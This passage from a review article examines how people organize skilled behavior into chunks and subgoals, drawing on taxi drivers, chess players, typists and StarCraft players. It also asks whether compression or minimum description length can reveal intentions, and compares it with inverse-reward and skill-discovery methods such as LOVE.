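which makes people's choices more consistent. Suppose two actions are equally common overall, and in one state the first pays 1 and the second pays 0. With β = 1, the original theory predicts that people will choose the better action 73% of the time there. With η = 0.5, this rises to 88%.

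The main evidence for the extra cost is that people respond more slowly when their policy leaves them uncertain about what to do. Lai and Gershman's model of response times already includes this uncertainty, but as a separate term outside the mental cost that shapes the policy. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues argue that if both quantities slow people down, both should be part of the cost. The slowing is not conclusive evidence, because a choice between two similar options could take longer without using more memory.

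The extra penalty on uncertainty might explain why some people fall below the original curve, but Garrido-Pérez and colleagues have not yet fitted their version to people's choices. Their version will be harder to fit than the original theory, because the procedure that finds the best policy in the original may stop at a worse one when uncertainty is penalized.

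## Observations of skilled behavior outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments so far gave people an unfamiliar task and at most a few hours to practice it. Taxi drivers, chess players, typists and video game players have often practiced for years. If they organize their behavior the way laboratory participants do, the findings probably extend to everyday life. But researchers can't control what these people have learned, which makes it harder to tell why they divide their activities as they do.

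### Taxi drivers calling out a route

To get a license, London taxi drivers must learn the streets within six miles of Charing Cross and recite routes from memory, street by street. Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning*, recorded 43 drivers calling out routes between places such as Chelsea Harbour and the London heliport. The drivers averaged about 20 years' experience. They typically thought for about 14 seconds before naming the first street, then named another every 1.8 seconds. The recordings cover 354 routes and 3,398 intervals between one street name and the next.

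A driver who plans by neighborhood should decide early which boundary streets to use, and should therefore name them quickly later. Drivers don't recognize all the boundaries on official maps, so the researchers used streets that taxi drivers had marked as boundaries in an earlier study.

| Feature | Time to name the next street |
|---|---|
| Neighborhood boundary | 8% shorter |
| Turn into the street | 14% longer |
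| Main road | 9% longer |
| Each additional street left on the route | 1% longer |
| Straight-line distance to the destination | no reliable effect |

The boundary effect is small, and its size is uncertain. The paper gives a 95% interval equivalent to about 5% to 11%, but its p-values are consistent with a wider interval, from about 1% to 14%. In a separate analysis, drivers named streets in Soho, the most clearly bounded district, about 15% faster than other streets.

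In Balaguer and colleagues' subway experiment, people slowed down at boundaries between lines. Griesbauer and colleagues suggest that this happened because those stations gave people more ways to continue, whereas a boundary street in London need not. That is plausible, but it means planning by region can make people either faster or slower at a boundary. Drivers might also name boundary streets faster because they know those names better. Griesbauer and colleagues found no effect of name length, but they did not measure how familiar the names were.

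Training may explain some of the hierarchy. Driving schools teach students to stretch a cotton thread across a map from start to destination and pick subgoals along it, often bridges, major roads or boundary streets. However, the schools don't explicitly teach the set of boundaries used in the study.

Drivers did little searching while they spoke. With two choices at each of 30 streets, there are more than a billion possible sequences, so someone still comparing them should start slowly and speed up. But the difference in response time between the first and last streets was about the same on routes of 30 streets as on routes of three. Drivers may have searched before they began to speak, but Griesbauer and colleagues left that period out because some drivers had also used it to ask questions.

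### The hardest junctions first

*Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning* (Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer, Brunec et al., 2025) did analyze the silent period. It appears to use the same recordings, since both papers count 43 drivers and 315 silent periods, so its results are not an independent replication.

*London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies* (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025) examines which decisions drivers make before naming the streets on a route. A driver who thought through the route in travel order would name later streets more slowly. The response times instead suggested that drivers first settled complex junctions, even distant ones, and then filled in the rest. Measures of path complexity predicted these priorities independently of measures of the city's physical layout.

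*Brain-inspired representations of urban space* (Manley and McNamee, 2026) reports that the taxi study found a role for the successor representation and for *local transition entropy*, which measures uncertainty about the next step. McNamee and colleagues' theory in *Efficient state-space modularization* uses the same kind of uncertainty to measure the complexity of planning. The taxi results therefore support the idea that people organize planning around its difficulty, but they don't show that drivers prefer routes with short descriptions.

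The evidence about silent thought is indirect, because researchers inferred which streets drivers had considered from how quickly the drivers later named them. Daniel McNamee told the Champalimaud Foundation that thinking ahead helps drivers call out streets much faster, but Griesbauer and colleagues found that drivers who thought for longer did not name streets faster on average. Both could be right if thinking ahead speeds up the naming of particular streets rather than whole routes. Drivers also took longer over physically longer streets, which suggests that they imagine the journey as well as the list of names.

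Taxi drivers described their thoughts for *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*, and a hierarchy of goals and subgoals was not a dominant feature of the plans they reported. But some reported choosing the destination's region first and then a route to it. The response times may therefore reflect a hierarchy that drivers use but rarely describe.

### Chess positions

Chess players acquire their skill over years of play and study, but the best-known evidence about their chunks comes from laboratory tests. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 back correctly from memory, the club player eight and the beginner four. When they rearranged the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had on real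 positions, and the master had no advantage.

To find the chunks, Chase and Simon also asked the players to copy a position they could look at whenever they wanted. Pieces placed after the same glance usually followed one another within two seconds. The researchers therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory test as the start of a new chunk.

The pieces within a chunk were also related on the board. In the copying task, 23% of the pairs placed in succession after a single glance were neighboring pieces of the same type and color, with one defending the other. Most of these were pawns in a chain. Only 1.6% of randomly chosen pairs would have all these relations, and only 0.9% of pairs separated by another glance did. Since the relations don't depend on the timing, they separately support the two-second rule.

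Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated the tests with 26 players and a computer display. After they subtracted the time needed to move the mouse, 79.5% of pieces placed after the same glance followed within two seconds, compared with 1.1% of those placed after a new glance. The memory test gave these results:

| Players | Real positions recalled | Random positions recalled |
|---|---|---|
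| 5 masters | 92% | 19% |
| 9 experts | 57% | 14% |
| 12 strong club players | 32% | 12% |

The masters used substantially larger chunks than the 1973 master, whose chunks had averaged 2.5 pieces. Players in the earlier study picked up several real pieces at once, so the size of their hands may have limited how large their chunks appeared. Gobet and Simon also propose that masters have *templates*, large stored patterns with slots for details that vary between games. *Chunks in expert memory*, a later comparison of physical and computer boards, found that players mostly replaced no more than three chunks, as the template theory predicts.

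Pauses are still an imperfect measure of chunks. Recall tends to slow as it goes on, so later pieces may look like separate chunks when they are not. A list of pauses also can't reveal chunks that overlap or contain one another.

Chess chunks could shorten the description of what a player remembers, unlike Sidney Smith's renaming of binary digits. There are 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, so specifying one piece and its location takes about 9.6 bits, and specifying four takes about 38. Earlier simulations suggested that an expert stores roughly 50,000 chunks. Naming one of them takes about 15.6 bits, so a four-piece chunk would save bits once it had occurred twice. The stored patterns rarely occur in random positions, so their names are of little use there.

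Chase and Simon did not calculate these lengths, and players could store familiar patterns without trying to shorten anything. The most economical set of patterns is also unclear. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that 2,500 chunks might be enough if each could apply anywhere on the board. Players would then store far fewer chunks, but naming a chunk and its location could take up to 17.3 bits. Gobet and Simon report that players recalled positions less well after researchers mirrored or shifted them, which suggests that chunks include locations.

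The knowledge chess players store depends on the openings they play. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes research in which players did much better with positions from openings they specialized in, so that a grandmaster would play only at the level of a master in an unfamiliar opening. When masters describe a position, they talk about the opening or the main plan and almost never mention the small clusters of pieces that the pauses reveal, perhaps because the clusters are too obvious to them.

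### Typing and StarCraft 2

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump explain skilled typing with two connected processes. *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve* describes them as an outer loop, which reads the text and passes on each word as a single chunk, and an inner loop, which produces the keystrokes. In that paper, Yamaguchi and Logan compared how people typed words with how they typed the same letters in scrambled order. Scrambling prevents typists from treating the letters as a familiar unit. They concluded that typing is organized hierarchically at several levels, including perception and memory.

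Scrambling a word keeps its letters but changes which ones are next to each other, so typists might type scrambled words more slowly partly because they have had less practice with the new letter pairs. Typists also did not have to discover where one chunk ends and the next begins, because spaces mark the boundaries in written language. In a later paper with the same main title, Yamaguchi and Logan found that typists formed new chunks when they typed the same material on six trials in a row. Repetition can therefore create a chunk within minutes, even in people who have typed for years.

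StarCraft 2, a strategy game in which players rapidly issue commands to an army, provides much larger records of people pursuing their own goals. In *Using video game telemetry data to research motor chunking, action latencies*, Thompson, McColeman and colleagues examined 996,163 action sequences from 3,317 players at seven levels of skill. The first action in a sequence took longer than the others, as in laboratory experiments on chunks. But players may also pause before the first action to look at the screen and decide what to do, even if the actions that follow are not stored as a unit.

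A later analysis by Thompson, McColeman and colleagues (2019), *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed*, concluded that fixed, automatic sequences could not explain how varied and fast the players' actions were. The delay before the first action is therefore not enough to establish that a whole sequence is a chunk. However, two case studies of game logs in *Master Maker* found that players did develop deeply ingrained habits, which differed from one player to another and which they could fall back on under pressure.

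### Description length in large records

Studies of chess pauses, typing speeds and game delays all infer chunks from timing. To test minimum description length directly, researchers would calculate how many bits it takes to encode a large record of skilled behavior, then compare the resulting predictions with those of other explanations, such as frequency, habit or planning effort. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have done this.

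*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) uses a small language model to encode 100 human chess games from Lichess, containing 6,005 moves. In one version, the model predicts the text of each game without help. In the other, a program lists the legal moves at every turn, and the model divides all its probability among them. For example, if the model alone gives the next move a probability of 10% and all the legal moves together 40%, the list raises the move's probability to 25% and reduces the bits needed to encode it from 3.3 to 2.

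The saving comes from the rules of chess, so games of random legal moves would also be shorter to encode once the rules are known. The study measures how well a computer system compresses the games and does not test theories of how people choose moves.

Some recent work on large datasets compares explanations of behavior but does not use description length. *Separable cognitive and motor decline tracked across adult life-span for goal-directed navigation* models players of a navigation game as balancing efficient movement toward the next subgoal against movement toward the most open view. A test of compression would need to include alternative explanations like these, because players who follow the open view can produce regular paths without trying to simplify them.

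The result would also depend on the units the observer chose. Two of the routes in the taxi study have eight and seven streets, but one covers 11 kilometers and the other 1.5. A third has 14 streets, the most of the three, but at 8.4 kilometers it is shorter than the 11-kilometer route. An observer who recorded every junction might rank the routes differently again.

### When the surroundings do the compressing

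A record of behavior can be highly compressible because the environment constrained the behavior, so compressibility alone is not evidence of how a person's mind organizes it. Suppose the only way from an office to a canteen is a corridor ten steps long. At 2 bits per step, a record of 50 trips takes 1,000 bits, while storing the ten steps as one chunk and calling it 50 times takes only about 136. But everyone who uses the corridor produces this sequence, including someone who decides where to go one step at a time. Once the observer takes the walls into account, the steps along the corridor need no bits, because nobody had a choice.

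The layout of city streets can also loosely structure people's movements. Manley and McNamee cite research in which the centrality of streets was associated with the number of people walking along them. Pedestrians could produce this pattern without knowing which streets are central. Software can have a similar effect. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021), a study of Amazon delivery routes, points out that showing drivers a route already divided into zones may lead them to plan by zone. Zones found in their routes could therefore reflect the software's hierarchy rather than the drivers' own.

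Another problem is that a pattern in many people's combined records need not describe any one of them. *A study of memory effects in a chess database* (2015) found that individual players' games came in bursts, but the bursts disappeared in the combined record of all players. Long-range correlations between games appeared in every group the researchers examined, and a statistical model reproduced them without simulating how a player thinks.

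An open floor allows more routes than a corridor. If the canteen is five steps east and five steps north, there are 252 shortest routes, and choosing one at random takes about 8 bits. Someone who takes the same route every day needs those 8 bits only once. Since no walls force this repetition, the person may have picked a route by chance on the first day and kept to it out of habit.

Which route they repeat is more informative, because habit could preserve any of the 252 routes, while a preference for short descriptions favors "five east, then five north" over an irregular zigzag. But that route also has only one turn, and people tend to prefer routes with fewer turns. The taxi drivers also took longer to name streets they had to turn into, so even a consistent preference for the simplest route could come from the effort of turning.

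## When a shorter description would reveal an intention

If a person takes the same route to the canteen every day, the record of their movements is easy to compress, whether the cause is habit, the layout of the building or a preference for simple plans. An observer who wants to know the person's intentions therefore needs a reason to think that the shortest description of the record matches how the person mentally organizes their behavior. The best available reason is that people may settle on hierarchies using the same measure of description length as the observer.

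### The argument

Let h be a hierarchy, meaning a set of subgoals and subroutines, and let L(h) be the number of bits it takes to describe h in a stated code. Suppose people adopt hierarchies with probability

P(h) ∝ 2^(−L(h))

so that each extra bit makes a hierarchy half as common. An observer who knows the code watches some behavior D. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person has hierarchy h is

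P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) × 2^(−L(h)) = 2^(−[L(h) + L(D | h)])

The most probable hierarchy is therefore the one with the smallest L(h) + L(D | h), the sum that minimum description length minimizes. An observer who always names this hierarchy will be right at least as often as one who uses any other rule, because for each possible record, no other answer is more likely to be correct.

An observer who always picks the shortest hierarchy will be right as often as possible, but can still be wrong often. If one hierarchy gives a total of 10 bits and its only rival gives 11, the odds are 2 to 1, and the observer will be wrong a third of the time. If there are eight rivals at 12 bits each, the shortest hierarchy is four times as probable as any one of them, but it is right only a third of the time. Watching for longer helps only if the rivals predict different actions.

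The argument also recovers only a hierarchy. To infer intentions from it, the observer has to assume that the person wanted to reach the states where its parts end.

### Seeing only part of a person's history

The person's hierarchy may suit everything they do, but the observer can measure only the behavior observed so far. In the earlier example of a five-step crossing, writing out one crossing takes about 7.9 bits. Even if the person has a routine for it, describing that crossing with the routine takes about 9.9 bits, because the observer must still write out the steps once and then use 2 more bits for the choice to call the routine.

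If the observer thought beforehand that the person was equally likely to have the routine or not, the results are as follows:

| Crossings seen, all by the same path | Bits without the routine | Bits with the routine | Odds that the person has the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 15 to 1 |
| 3 | 23.8 | 13.9 | about 920 to 1 |

Someone who makes this crossing in ten different tasks saves about 51 bits by storing the routine. An observer who sees only one of those tasks will conclude that the routine probably doesn't exist. The observer reasons correctly from the description length of a single crossing, but the saving comes from reusing the routine across all ten tasks.

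A second crossing reverses the conclusion, but it would reverse again if the person made enough other choices at places where the routine was available. The observer could also find out more about the person's tasks. In the theory of Solway and colleagues, the best hierarchy depends only on the tasks and their solutions, so an observer who knew these could work it out without watching the person. But some of the relevant tasks may be long past. A former restaurant cook may still chop one onion using a routine that was worth learning only for someone who had to chop hundreds.

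### Several programs for the same actions

The observer's code may also differ from the person's. In the Lightbot experiment, some programs with different subroutines made the robot do the same thing. For an observer who sees only the robot, each of these programs has P(D | h) = 1. The observer can rule out programs that would have produced other actions, but can rank the remaining ones only by what they assumed beforehand.

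In one problem, the program people usually wrote was the same length as two rarer ones that produced the same actions. An observer who compared the three by counting instructions would give each a probability of one-third. In another problem, the usual program was longer than a rare one. If it was one instruction longer, an observer using the length penalty that Correa and colleagues estimated from their participants would give the usual program a probability of 27% and the rare one 73%.

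The observer could do better with a code that reflects people's reuse bias by making repeated calls to the same subroutine shorter. However, participants varied in how they balanced subroutine use against program length, so a code that fits a group may give the wrong answer for one of its members.

### Blocking the usual route

Even if the observer finds the right chunks, the result of each one is not enough to show that the person was aiming at it. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1918) gives buttoning clothes, playing the piano and saying prayers as examples of acts that people first perform deliberately and later perform while thinking about something else. He notes that these acts still bring about ends that people pursue deliberately at other times.

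Bottlenecks have a similar problem. If the only way from an office to a canteen is through the lobby, everyone going to lunch passes through it. The same record could come from someone who wants to collect the mail there, someone who goes that way out of habit, or someone who is thinking only of lunch.

The *blocked-route test* separates them by changing which routes are available. The observer closes the usual corridor to the lobby, leaves a longer one open, and opens a door that leads straight to the canteen. In a second test, the observer leaves the usual corridor and the new door open but has someone deliver the mail to the person's desk.

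| Why the person goes through the lobby | Usual corridor closed | Mail already delivered |
|---|---|---|
| To collect the mail | takes the longer corridor to the lobby | takes the new door |
| Out of habit | walks to the closed corridor, then takes the new door | still goes through the lobby |
| Only to get to the canteen | takes the new door | takes the new door |

The tests work only if the person knows about the new door. The longer corridor must also be short enough, or a person who wants the mail may decide to get it later. The route through the lobby must be longer than the route through the new door, or someone who wants only lunch might choose the lobby when working out a new route. None of the navigation experiments described earlier closed a route to a subgoal partway through a trip, so they did not test their participants' reported subgoals in this way.

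The test with the delivered mail resembles a definition of intention that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues developed for artificial agents in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). In its simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he could get the money without it, but he would still want to if something else were certain to destroy the car. Bob therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

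Compression would not help tell these outcomes apart. If every such fire led to both a payment and a wrecked car, the shortest record would store them together.

People can also have several reasons for an action. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing her the tax deduction alone might not change her decision, so testing one outcome at a time could miss that she intends it. In their full definition, the intended outcomes are therefore the smallest set that, if guaranteed together, would make another action just as good. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, is not in that set.

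Ward and colleagues also define intention purely in terms of behavior, so an observer can infer it without knowing what the agent believes or wants. The two definitions agree if the agent always adapts to changes in its surroundings in the best way, and only when it has something to gain. People acting out of habit don't adapt this way, so the person who still goes through the lobby after the mail has arrived would seem to want something there.

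### Correcting for habit

Habit can also make people seem to prefer the wrong thing. In the earlier three-state example of policy compression, action A is right in states 1 and 2, and action B is right in state 3. With β = 1, the person still chooses A 69.4% of the time in state 3.

An observer who knows nothing about habit might assume that people choose more valuable actions more often, and that the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another equals the difference in their value. In state 3, the odds of choosing A over B are 69.4 to 30.6, so the observer would conclude that A is worth 0.82 more than B.

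Under policy compression, however, these log odds have two parts:

log [π(A | s) / π(B | s)] = β[Q(s, A) − Q(s, B)] + log [P(A) / P(B)]

The first part is the difference in value, and the second is the pull toward actions that are common overall. The overall odds of A are 86.1 to 13.9, and their logarithm is 1.82. Subtracting this from the log odds in each state leaves the difference in value:

| State | A chosen | Log odds of A | After subtracting 1.82 | True advantage of A |
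|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 94.4% | 2.82 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 69.4% | 0.82 | −1.00 | −1 |

The correction works only if the observer has watched the person in all three states. Someone who has seen only state 3 would take 69.4% as the overall frequency of A, subtract 0.82 from 0.82, and conclude that the person doesn't care which action they take.

Inferring the intention also depends on having the right theory of habit. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues propose a version of policy compression that adds a separate penalty for uncertainty about what to do. In their version, the log odds of choosing A over B are the difference in value plus the log odds from habit, all divided by 1 − η. Suppose η = 0.5, the person chooses A three times as often as B overall (log odds of about 1.1), and B is worth 0.5 more than A in the current state. The observed log odds are then 2 × (−0.5 + 1.1) = 1.2. An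 observer who subtracts 1.1 gets 0.1 and wrongly infers that A is slightly better. To recover the correct difference of −0.5, the observer would have to halve the log odds before subtracting.

How often someone pressed each key overall would not reveal a habit tied to one image, like the habits in Collins's model. Someone who pressed the wrong key for that image out of habit could look the same as someone who preferred that key.

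### Why simplicity alone is not enough

The correction worked because the observer knew how the person turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know this. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's wants into behavior, including skills, habits and biases. The observer has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each state. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

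Every reward function fits some planner, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the rewards are. More data would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. In the three-state example, all of these pairs produce exactly the same choices:

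| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| The right action in every state | favors rewarding actions and common actions |
| A in every state, but less strongly in state 3 | favors rewarding actions, with no pull toward common ones |
| The wrong action in every state | avoids rewarding actions and favors common ones |
| Nothing | follows a fixed table of probabilities |

An observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who usually gets what they want from one who wants the opposite and usually fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. By this measure, the third pair is almost exactly as simple as the first, because a programmer can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of the rewards and making the planner reverse it back.

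The fourth pair is also among the simplest. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function contains everything needed to calculate the policy. With a few more instructions, it can output a planner that always follows this policy and a reward function that is zero everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than these. For example, researchers found that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to specify how large this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds after hearing the other side explained.

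This part of their argument is less convincing. Any complete description of people's behavior must reproduce the effect of those digits, whether or not we call the effect a bias. If people's behavior comes from something like wants and a planner, describing these might be the shortest way to describe the behavior. But the observer would still face the problem of the reversed pair, since describing that pair would take about as many words as describing the true one.

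The usual reply is that an observer of people does not start from nothing. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, the probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. This has no value until the observer decides how likely each planner is, and research on human planning can help with that. In the experiments on policy compression, researchers set the rewards themselves, so they could use people's choices to estimate the planner. An observer could then assume that a new person, whose wants are unknown, has a similar planner. If the estimate is right, the second and fourth pairs in the table become much less likely.

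The third pair is harder to eliminate. Participants who wanted to lose money, and were bad at it, would have pressed the same keys as participants who wanted to earn it. Hardly anyone would take this possibility seriously, but the key presses can't rule it out, so people must reject it because of beliefs they already hold. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so people must share many of these assumptions.

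Armstrong and Mindermann also consider deriving the planner from the idea that people make good use of limited computation, as the theories of planning cost and policy compression do. They accept that this could in principle show which planners are likely, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The objection about evolution applies mainly to attempts to explain biases by the environments in which people evolved. It is weaker against a planner that researchers estimated from paid participants' choices.

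The blocked-route test also needs a normative assumption. A person's policy includes what they would do if the corridor were closed, so a planner that wants nothing and follows a fixed table could take the same detour. To treat the detour as evidence that the person wants the mail, the observer must assume that people generally act to get what they want.

### When the person is teaching

People who know that someone is learning from them may behave differently. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals, knowing which one had the reward. The researchers paid one group for reaching it and told the other that their bonus would depend on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Reaching the goal was enough to show where it was, but the second group still tended to take the less ambiguous route. For each of two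 goals, they took it on an average of 1.8 out of three trials, compared with 1.1 for the first group.

In Ho and colleagues' model, a teacher chooses a route according to what a learner would conclude from it:

P(route | R) ∝ [P(R | route)]^α

Here P(R | route) is the probability that the learner would give to the true reward function R after seeing the route, if the learner assumed that the teacher was only doing the task. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favors informative routes. Suppose people heading for goal X take an outer route and an inner route 45% of the time each, while people heading for goal Y take the outer route 2% of the time and the inner route 8% of the time. A learner who starts out thinking both goals are equally likely will be 96% sure of X after seeing the outer route and 85% sure after seeing the inner one. A teacher heading for X who chooses between these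 two routes with α = 10 will take the outer one 77% of the time.

The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Participants knew which colors were safe and which lost them points. Those who were showing a partner which colors were safe visited more of the colors and stayed on colored tiles more than those who were just doing the task. They also returned to tiles they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Their detours did not reduce the points they earned, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would give up to make their meaning clear.

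An observer who compressed these demonstrations could easily misread them. If a person steps back and forth between two safe tiles, storing the loop as a chunk may shorten the record. But the person wanted to teach their partner that both colors were safe, not to reach the tile at the end of the loop. A description of the movements alone leaves out this intention, which concerns the partner's beliefs.

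People's demonstrations can still be more informative when they are teaching, even if the observer doesn't realize it. In the 2016 paper, a standard algorithm for inferring rewards learned them more accurately from showing than from doing, although it treated both as ordinary attempts to earn points.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, had other people watch the movements of 58 demonstrators on the colored grid and judge which colors were safe. The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing, but only 1.14 times as high when observers were told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the demonstrators did rather than from observers knowing why they did it.

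Ho and colleagues also describe how people teaching someone to tie shoes move slowly, exaggerate, repeat the important steps and pause at them. In the experiments on practiced key presses, a pause often meant that a person was starting a new chunk. In a lesson, the teacher may be pausing to get the learner's attention, so an observer who uses pauses to find chunks needs to know whether the person is teaching. The movements themselves give some evidence of this. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer who was unsure whether each demonstrator was trying to communicate, and the observer assigned a higher probability of communication to the people who had been showing.

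## Tests of inferred subgoals against people's own

A program that divides a recorded demonstration into parts will always produce some division. To find out whether the parts match what the person was trying to do, researchers need something to compare them with. Suppose a program watches a cook and marks a boundary after the last tomato. Researchers could check that boundary against:

- a *programmed ground truth*, if the cook is a simulation and its programmer gave it a list of subgoals
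- *annotators' labels*, from people who watch the recording and mark where each part ends
- *the demonstrator's own report* of what they were trying to do
- *later performance*, such as whether a robot that has "slice a tomato" as a subroutine learns the next recipe faster

Only the cook's own report is direct evidence of what the cook intended. Annotators can mistake a habit for a goal, and a subroutine can help a robot even if it ends at a point the cook never cared about.

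### How one compression-based method finds boundaries

Many earlier methods looked for subroutines that made the recorded actions as probable as possible. But one long subroutine can reproduce a whole demonstration perfectly, and so can a separate subroutine for every action. To choose between such divisions, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, added a preference for short codes. Their method, LOVE, trains neural networks to do three jobs:

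1. One gives the probability of each action, given the state and the current subroutine.
2. One decides when the current subroutine stops.
3. One looks at the whole demonstration and infers which subroutine was running at each moment.

The first two are enough to reproduce a demonstration from a list of subroutine names, with one name for each boundary. The average length of that list is

code length = n × H(z)

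where n is the average number of subroutines in a demonstration and H(z) is the average number of bits needed to name one. LOVE minimizes this length while keeping the recorded actions sufficiently probable. Every boundary costs bits, so LOVE tends to keep one only where the next actions depend on something that the state and the current subroutine don't reveal.

In a simple test, each sequence had six blocks of three colored frames. Each block had a 40% chance of being yellow, 40% of being blue, and 20% of being green. Encoding a block takes about 1.5 bits on average, so a sequence takes 9.1 bits, compared with 27.4 if every frame is encoded separately. LOVE came close to the shortest possible code length.

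But naming the blocks in pairs would also take 9.1 bits, because there would be half as many names to send, each twice as long. The program would have to store nine kinds of pair instead of three kinds of block, but LOVE's formula does not count storage. In terms of minimum description length, the formula includes L(D | H) but leaves out L(H). Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on neural networks' tendency to settle on simple solutions. LOVE also has a fixed maximum number of subroutines.

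The main test used 2,000 demonstrations in which a simulated agent collected three objects from a grid in a set order. The recordings did not include the list of objects, so a method could not read the next object from the state. The researchers counted a boundary as correct if it fell where the agent picked up an object. In the table, precision is the share of a method's boundaries that were correct, recall is the share of pickups that the method marked with a boundary, and F1 combines the two.

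| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 90% | 94% | 0.92 |
| VTA | 19% | 99% | 0.32 |
| DDO | 19% | 100% | 0.32 |
| VTA with a minimum subroutine length | 27% | 53% | 0.36 |
| DDO with a minimum subroutine length | 26% | 53% | 0.35 |

DDO and VTA, two earlier methods, found nearly every correct boundary only because they started a new subroutine at almost every step. LOVE did clearly better in 2022, but the demonstrations came from a search algorithm whose subgoals the researchers had chosen.

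Jiang and colleagues also gave the subroutines to a program learning new tasks. When the tasks again had three objects, DDO's subroutines with a minimum length helped about as much as LOVE's. DDO's subroutines ended in seemingly random places, but they moved the agent toward objects. A subroutine can therefore improve later performance without ending at a subgoal.

How much LOVE's subroutines help also depends on the environment. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) compared how much practice a learner needed with and without them. With the subroutines, it needed less than 0.001% as much practice in a cliff-walking task but 73% as much on a small Rubik's cube, where the solutions were much harder to compress.

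### Compression-based methods in 2024–2026

Later methods also avoid measuring the full description length. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) adds a penalty like LOVE's and limits the size of the subroutine library instead of counting the bits needed to store it.

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) applies compression only after another step has placed the lowest-level boundaries by grouping neighboring video frames that look alike. An algorithm called Sequitur then replaces each repeated pair of neighboring segments with a new symbol, and drops symbols used only once. If one recording contains "wood, workbench, pickaxe" and another contains "wood, workbench, sword", Sequitur stores "wood, workbench" as a unit. Sequitur can't correct a boundary that the first step misplaced.

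Harvey and colleagues report that their method produced better hierarchies than two earlier methods in Minecraft and a simpler game based on it. They generated the correct labels from events the games recorded, such as a block of wood entering the inventory. The demonstrators were a planning algorithm and an AI model, so the study could not ask people what their subgoals were.

*REFACTOR-VLA* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) used recordings of people controlling robot arms. The system stores a reusable program only if this saves more than about 6 bits, and it found three such programs in the written task instructions. Another part of the system grouped stretches of movement by their predicted effects. The researchers compared these groups with the task each recording came from. This comparison does not test whether the system found the parts within a task.

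Other studies compare inferred parts with labels, but a method can score well even when its boundaries are misplaced. *SparTa* (2026) measures the difference between the number of events a method finds and the number labeled, so a method that finds ten events where the labels list ten gets a perfect score even if every boundary is in the wrong place. Its own method also marked accidents, such as bumping into a cabinet door, as separate events. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) compares its results with labeled subtasks in human demonstrations, where performances of the same subtask varied considerably.

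Some researchers now use compression to improve AI agents rather than to interpret people. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) trains agents by rewarding successful behavior that can be described briefly. *SkillZip* (2026) shortens agents' written instructions but never deletes a rule just because it occurs only once. An observer inferring a person's intentions needs a similar safeguard, because people may pursue an important goal only once.

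### How people infer subgoals

People also divide up the behavior they watch. In *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action* (Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015), 43 students watched a 23-minute film of someone handling a bottle, assembled from 12 short clips, such as blowing into the bottle or reading its label. The researchers grouped the clips into four "actions" of three clips each and showed each action 90 times. The clips within an action always played in the same order, and any of the other three actions could follow.

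The students then watched ten more minutes and pressed a key whenever they thought a natural and meaningful unit had ended. They could find the units from the order of the clips alone. A model that favors a small set of short actions could too. Its reuse rule is essentially the same as the one in Correa and colleagues' grammar induction, and gives frequent actions a higher probability of recurring. With suitable settings, the model found every boundary and added no false ones. Buchsbaum and colleagues compared it with people qualitatively, because they wanted to know which cues people use rather than how closely a model could match their responses.

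Storing the four actions also shortens the description of the film, from about 3,870 bits to about 760. In this case, people identified the same parts that the shortest description uses, but the actor never intended them as units, because the researchers had put the clips together at random.

In further experiments, people judged a sequence more coherent and meaningful if it caused something to happen than if it was equally predictable but had no effect. When predictability and effects suggested different boundaries, both influenced people's judgments.

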